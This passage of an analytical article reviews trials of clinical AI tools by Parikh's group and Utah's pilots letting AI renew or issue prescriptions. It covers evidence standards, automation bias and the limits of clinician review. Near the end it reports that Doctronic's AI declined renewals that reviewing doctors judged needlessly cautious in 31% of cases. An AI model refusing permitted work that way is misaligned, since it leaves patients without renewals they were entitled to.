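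The Dana-Farber trial suggests that a simpler way of choosing patients might be enough. Its researchers chose 1,051 patients who were starting treatments associated with a poor prognosis, rather than using a mortality model like Penn's. Conversation rates within 60 days were 10.7% with no nudges, 16.7% with an email to the clinician and 17.3% with both the email and a letter to the patient. Only the combination was significantly better than no nudges. The hospitals and follow-up periods differ too much to compare these figures directly with Penn's.

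Nudges also have a reasonable record in general. Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026), in *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, pooled the randomized trials and estimated that nudging clinicians roughly doubled the odds of a documented conversation, though they had at least some concerns about bias in every trial. Still, because reminders often produce increases anyway, the large increase at Penn is weak evidence for the algorithm's value.

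### Making palliative care the default

In a Tennessee trial, Parikh's group relied less on doctors to act. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, studied 562 patients with advanced lung cancer or digestive cancers other than colorectal cancer. They wanted more of these patients to see specialists in palliative care, which treats the symptoms and distress of serious illness and can be given alongside cancer treatment.

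An algorithm chose the patients, but it was much simpler than Penn's model. It added up points for risk factors taken from national guidelines, and research staff checked the charts for errors. At seven of the 15 clinics, chosen at random, the doctor then received a message explaining why the patient qualified for a referral. The doctor could opt out by replying with a reason. If the doctor did nothing for 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment.

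Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at these clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% at the others. Doctors opted out for 31 of 296 patients, and 166 of the remaining 265 accepted the offer. Both groups of clinics used the same score to identify patients and received the same kind of peer comparison reports, so the difference must come from the default and the nurse's call.

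This is the clearest evidence from Parikh's trials about how to change care, but it is weak evidence about trust in algorithms, because a doctor who never opened the message counted as having let the referral go ahead. Parikh argued in 2023 that trust matters because clinicians have to act, but the patients here got appointments when their clinicians did nothing.

Patients' quality of life and sense of being heard didn't improve, but only 78 patients completed a survey at 24 weeks, so the trial could have missed a benefit. Among patients who died, 6 of 92 in the intervention group and 14 of 87 in the control group received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Survival was similar in the two groups.

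The setting is a strength because most Americans with cancer are treated at community clinics like these. The endpoint is again an intermediate step toward a benefit for patients. Some earlier trials, mostly at academic hospitals, found that palliative care improved quality of life, but patients in some of those trials had as many as six visits. Patients who saw a specialist in Tennessee typically had about three, so those findings may not apply to them.

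### Explaining a prediction

Defaults can work even when doctors don't understand the algorithm. Parikh also wants to give doctors reasons to believe the algorithm. This requires explainability, the ability to tell why a model gave a patient a particular result.

Shapley values are a common way to explain a model's prediction by dividing it among the inputs. Suppose a model's baseline risk of death is 10%. Adding the patient's albumin result alone raises it to 20%, adding age alone raises it to 14%, and adding both raises it to 30%. Albumin contributes 10 points if the method adds it first and 16 if it adds it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13 points. Age gets the other 7 points of the 20-point rise. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order.

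Parikh said in 2023 that the lab had used Shapley values often but had mostly stopped because the explanations tended to be "gobbledygook." An explanation might list a red blood cell measurement that Parikh never looks at as the main reason for a high risk of death, or flag an albumin level below 4.5 as a warning sign when doctors are used to a threshold of 3.5. Shapley values show which inputs moved the model's prediction, and those may not be what is making the patient sick.

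Explanations written by a language model can fail more obviously. Parikh showed the audience one in which the model put a lung nodule on the wrong side of the chest and ruled out swollen lymph nodes based on a single slice of the scan. Parikh worries that bad explanations will make doctors distrust a system that is usually right. Parikh's lab proposes giving the model clinical rules first, such as the standard thresholds for lab results, so that its explanations use terms doctors recognize. At the time of the talk, Parikh hadn't seen this method deployed.

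Some evidence favors Shapley values. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's predictions and Shapley explanations. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but they got the predictions and explanations together, so the explanations may have added nothing.

Parikh said that the point of an explanation is to get people to believe a prediction so that they'll act on it. The risk of his approach is that a familiar-sounding explanation could also make a wrong prediction more convincing. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, describes studies whose authors warned that explanations can cause both too little trust and too much. A good test would therefore include cases where the algorithm is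 wrong and measure how often clinicians notice.

### Research staff and AI reading the same charts

In 2026, Parikh's group published a trial in *Nature Communications* that offers some evidence on what happens when AI is wrong. The trial studied prescreening, in which research staff search medical records for patients who might be eligible for cancer trials. Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* describes the setup as presented at a 2025 conference. Two research coordinators reviewed 356 charts of patients with lung or colorectal cancer, and random assignment determined whether they worked alone or with AI that highlighted relevant information.

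Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff were right 76% of the time with AI and 71% without it. AI alone was less accurate than staff alone, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. AI helped staff most with biomarkers, the features of a tumor that often determine which drugs a patient can try, raising accuracy from 81% to 91%. Staff did worse with AI than without it on performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily activities.

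Reviews took about 37 minutes per chart with or without the AI. Parikh had planned to make time the main outcome and hadn't necessarily expected accuracy to improve. According to ASCO's abstract for the interim analysis, the trial was designed to include enough charts to assess timeliness. In 2024, Clinical Trials Arena reported an announcement by Mendel AI, the tool's maker, that prescreening had become faster and more accurate. The final results support only the improvement in accuracy.

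Parikh thinks staff spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work, which may help prevent over-reliance, though it didn't prevent it entirely. When the AI was badly wrong, staff who used it performed worse. Parikh attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. When the AI was right but staff were skeptical, staff and AI together did worse than the AI alone, which Parikh calls confirmation bias.

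Because of these errors, telling staff to trust the AI more would probably help with some criteria and do harm with others. Staff need to know which of its answers are reliable, which requires measuring its accuracy on each criterion. A cancer center could, for example, show staff the AI's findings on biomarkers and hide its ratings of performance status.

The trial meets Parikh's standard for a comparator better than the others, because it compared staff alone, AI alone and both together. But it used past records from one cancer center, so it couldn't show a benefit to patients. Mendel AI, in which Parikh owns stock, paid for the study, though Winship says the company had no role in its design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. Parikh estimates that a busy center could offer a clinical trial to at least one more patient a day. To check that, researchers would have to use the tool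 on current patients and count how many more are offered a trial and enroll.

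## Should AI treat patients without a clinician's review?

In Parikh's trials, a clinician or research coordinator could always overrule the software. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs on its own if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. Schweikert had introduced similar bills in 2021 and 2023, and neither got out of committee. Stewart (2025) asked Parikh about the 2025 bill in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*, an article for the medical news site Medscape.

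### Parikh's case against the bill

Parikh thought the legislation was moving too fast. He said there was no evidence that any AI "operating in the wild" prescribed as well as a physician. He blamed this partly on researchers' datasets, which are noisy and leave out many of the factors that influence how a drug works in a particular patient. He would rather have deeper data, including genetic and socioeconomic factors, even if that meant studying fewer patients.

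This argument is stronger for some prescriptions than for others. Choosing a cancer drug can depend on the tumor's genetics and many other factors. Renewing a blood pressure pill that a patient has taken for years mostly requires checking that nothing important has changed, and better genetic data wouldn't help much with that.

Parikh called the bill's requirement for FDA authorization "a little bit of a red herring" as a guarantee of good evidence. He said AI devices face lower standards than drugs and other devices, and the bill would accept 510(k) clearance.

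Parikh considers that route especially unsuitable for software because a hospital might use a traditional device on one or two patients a day but run an algorithm on every inpatient. If each harms one patient in 100, a device used on two patients a day harms someone about every seven weeks, while an algorithm used on 500 harms five people a day. But the benefits also grow with scale, and hospitals use simple devices such as pulse oximeters on most inpatients too, so scale alone doesn't show that software needs a different route. It does mean that a fault discovered only after a product is on sale can harm many more patients.

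Parikh also told Stewart that it would be enough to run a trial that randomized patients to get drugs based on the AI's recommendations or not. The AI would pass if it made decisions faster with equivalent performance or if patients did better. Reanalyzing an old trial wouldn't count. By this standard, AI doesn't have to outperform doctors, and a doctor doesn't have to review its decisions after it passes.

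When mistakes are rare, researchers need many patients to show that AI is as safe as doctors. Suppose 2% of doctors' renewals lead to a harmful mistake, and researchers want to rule out a rate of 3% or more for AI. If the AI's true rate is also 2%, the researchers need about 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out the higher rate.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah let the startup Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions without waiting for Congress or a randomized trial, under a state program that temporarily waives rules for companies testing AI. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the process. A chatbot asks patients about their prescriptions and medical history, and looks them up in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient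 to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can't renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new drug. Patients pay $4 per renewal.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three planned phases of progressively looser oversight. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in phase three, doctors check only a random sample. Some accounts say the AI works without human oversight after the first 250 renewals. That is true in the sense that matters most to a patient, because a review done after the AI issues a renewal can't stop a bad one from going out.

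A run of 250 renewals is a fairly weak test. If the AI made a serious mistake in one of every 200 renewals, there would be a 29% chance of seeing none in the first 250. The state has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals to move to phase two, so a good record with cholesterol drugs no longer counts toward antidepressants.

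### The objections of Gerke, Parikh and Cohen

Parikh criticized the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with two law professors, Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois and I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard. They grant that it could do some good. They acknowledge that automated refill programs have meaningfully increased how reliably patients take drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, according to *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, a Guts and Growth blog post that quotes the article at length.

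But they question whether the pilot targets the right problem. Patients also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or complicated schedules, which automatic renewal doesn't fix. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and even that share seems to include people who can't afford the medicine.

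Their main clinical objection concerns drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose health can change quickly. A doctor who handles a renewal may notice early toxic effects or worsening disease. If the AI keeps renewing a drug with no end date, patients may also miss the conversation in which a doctor would have taken them off it.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives two examples from Doctronic's list, levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Patients need blood tests to take either one safely. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public documents showing that Doctronic's system has access to lab results. The system is supposed to send complicated cases to a doctor, but the researchers note that its rules can't do this based on data the system doesn't have.

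Utah has addressed some of this. Patients can get only a limited number of refills before they have to see a clinician in person or by video. The state also removed two risky drugs: flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines. But a patient's kidneys can still get worse between visits.

Gerke, Parikh and Cohen also doubt that the pilot is legal. They think the software is probably a medical device, and the FDA reportedly hasn't reviewed it. Federal law also treats a prescription drug as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law." Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

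Utah's answer is that every renewal goes out under the name and license of a doctor, who approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. This is a good answer in phase one, because a doctor approves each renewal. Later, its strength depends on whether approving a protocol in advance counts as authorizing everything the AI does under it. Gerke says in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper* that the plain text of the law requires a licensed human. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

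The Healthy Technology Act could settle who may prescribe, but it wouldn't provide the missing evidence. The clinical objections would be just as strong if the pilot were clearly legal.

### Mello's more favorable view

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, viewed the pilot more favorably in *JAMA Health Forum*. Patients in rural areas may have trouble finding a doctor to renew a prescription, and others can't afford the visit. Mello wrote that the program therefore "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand," as Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports. She credits the early review by doctors, the transfer of complex cases and a contract that stops Doctronic from using patients' data for other purposes.

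Mello (2026) also has reservations, noting in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the system launched with little evidence of how well it worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit, when they can check on other health problems. Slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list Mello as a member of the state program's advisory group.

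Both sides see possible benefits and want more oversight, but they emphasize different patients. A one-minute renewal may leave a patient worse off if a doctor would have ordered a blood test, but better off if the patient would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills, even if the AI's check is shallow. By Parikh's own standard of an appropriate benchmark, the AI should be compared with the care these patients would otherwise have received, and some of them would have received none.

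Utah could have measured this by offering the service to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions were about to expire. Researchers could then have compared the two groups' medication use, side effects and doctor visits. That would have come close to the trial Parikh described to Stewart, and it would have measured the loss of visits that worries Mello. The pilot mostly compares the AI's answers with a doctor's, which can't measure any of these outcomes.

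### What the pilot has found

Before launch, Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Renewing prescriptions is a different task. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while the main danger in a renewal is missing a slow change in someone who feels fine.

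In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that nobody had told the board about the agreement until the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a reasonable answer about phase one, but the board also objected to what would follow. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

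In August, while the pilot was still in phase one, Fierce Healthcare reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI 97% of the time.

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second opinion could only raise it. No second doctor reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first had approved, and some of those might have drawn objections too. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. However, the AI seems to err on the side of caution. When it declined to renew, the reviewing doctors thought it was being too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. The earlier results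 would then be less informative, since they came from a more cautious version.

Nonalgorithmic relays more recent figures from the Utah radio station KUER, based on data Doctronic reported to the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. The company reports no adverse events.

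That is good news, but doctors were checking the AI's work, so the result can't show that the AI would be safe alone, particularly since the doctors objected to some of its renewals. The numbers are also small. Even if all 600 renewals had gone out unchecked and harmed nobody, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 200. A trial of the size worked out above would need more than twice as many patients as the pilot had requests in nine months.

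There is even less evidence of benefit. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence on benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but it means Utah could end advance review of renewals before it knows whether the service helps anyone.

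An independent review, which Mello had found missing from the original plan, has now begun. Nonalgorithmic reports that 10 volunteer clinicians are doing it rather than an official auditor. The state's published term for the pilot ended in October 2026, but the service still appeared to be running in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended the pilot.

### First prescriptions for acne

Gerke, Parikh and Cohen warned that the pilot could lead to AI writing first prescriptions, and within months it did. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Writing a first prescription is a bigger step than renewing one because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

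The state compensated by making the task much narrower. Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. At first, two doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued once doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has never missed a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. Later, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

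A mistake with an acne cream will usually do less damage than one with a heart failure drug, so a first prescription from Nolla may well be safer than some of Doctronic's renewals. It also seems closer to the narrow uses in which Parikh and co-authors thought autonomy might help. But 95% agreement is little guide to how bad the other 5% are, and doctors who judge a case from the same photographs and answers as the AI may share its mistakes.

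Utah is expanding the program quickly. The state has also authorized refill pilots by Legion Health and August AI, and a physical therapy pilot by Expect Fitness. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports further agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. In its slides, the state asked the medical board for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

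### Can a clinician catch the AI's mistakes?

Gerke said in the Illinois release that "clinicians need to be in the loop." Parikh's comment on Utah was milder. He said in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* that AI may help streamline some routine care, but that health care decisions still require attention to context, safety and accountability.

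Parikh is also open to much more ambitious uses of AI. He told Emory University that autonomous agents able to match or surpass humans at prognosis or treatment decisions "could revolutionize oncology" by getting better treatments to patients faster. He thought they might be a few years away and said the lab would test them in well-designed trials. That fits what he told Stewart about prescribing. He objects to autonomy without evidence and has said what evidence would change his mind.

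Keeping a clinician in the loop needs evidence too. The legal scholar Nicholson Price has argued that clinicians often lack the time or knowledge to catch an AI's errors, and a 2026 article in the *BMJ* made a similar case. Time will be a particular problem if AI companies achieve their goals. Oskowitz hopes that handing routine tasks to Doctronic will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today. A doctor who reviews 200 renewals a day from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time will see about two mistakes a day, and could easily start approving everything.

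Doctronic's results also show that human review can be inconsistent. The first doctor held up 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, and in about two thirds of those cases the second doctor sided with the AI. Either the first doctors were often too strict or the second were too lenient. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about a blood test, they might not know there was a problem.

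Comparisons of AI alone with doctors using AI also give little support for keeping a clinician in the loop. In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4. However, written cases favor AI because somebody has already examined the patient and written down what matters. Parikh's prescreening trial was more favorable to the combination of human and AI, despite some automation bias.

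Parikh can accept most of this criticism, because his standard doesn't assume that clinicians are good at catching errors. A trial could compare doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors reviewing the AI's decisions. If review only added delay, Parikh's reasoning would support dropping it for that task. If review prevented serious mistakes, the trial would show how many, and the state could decide whether preventing them justified the doctors' time.

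Parikh has a harder time saying what should happen before anyone has run such a trial. Requiring a clinician's review in the meantime would hurt patients who can't get an appointment and have to wait, and nobody has shown that a hurried review makes patients much safer. A trial of a few thousand patients also can't rule out a mistake that kills one in 50,000. Somebody would have to keep looking for such mistakes after approval. That would be hard with Doctronic's patients, who may fill their prescriptions at one pharmacy, fall ill weeks later and go to a hospital where nobody has heard of the company.
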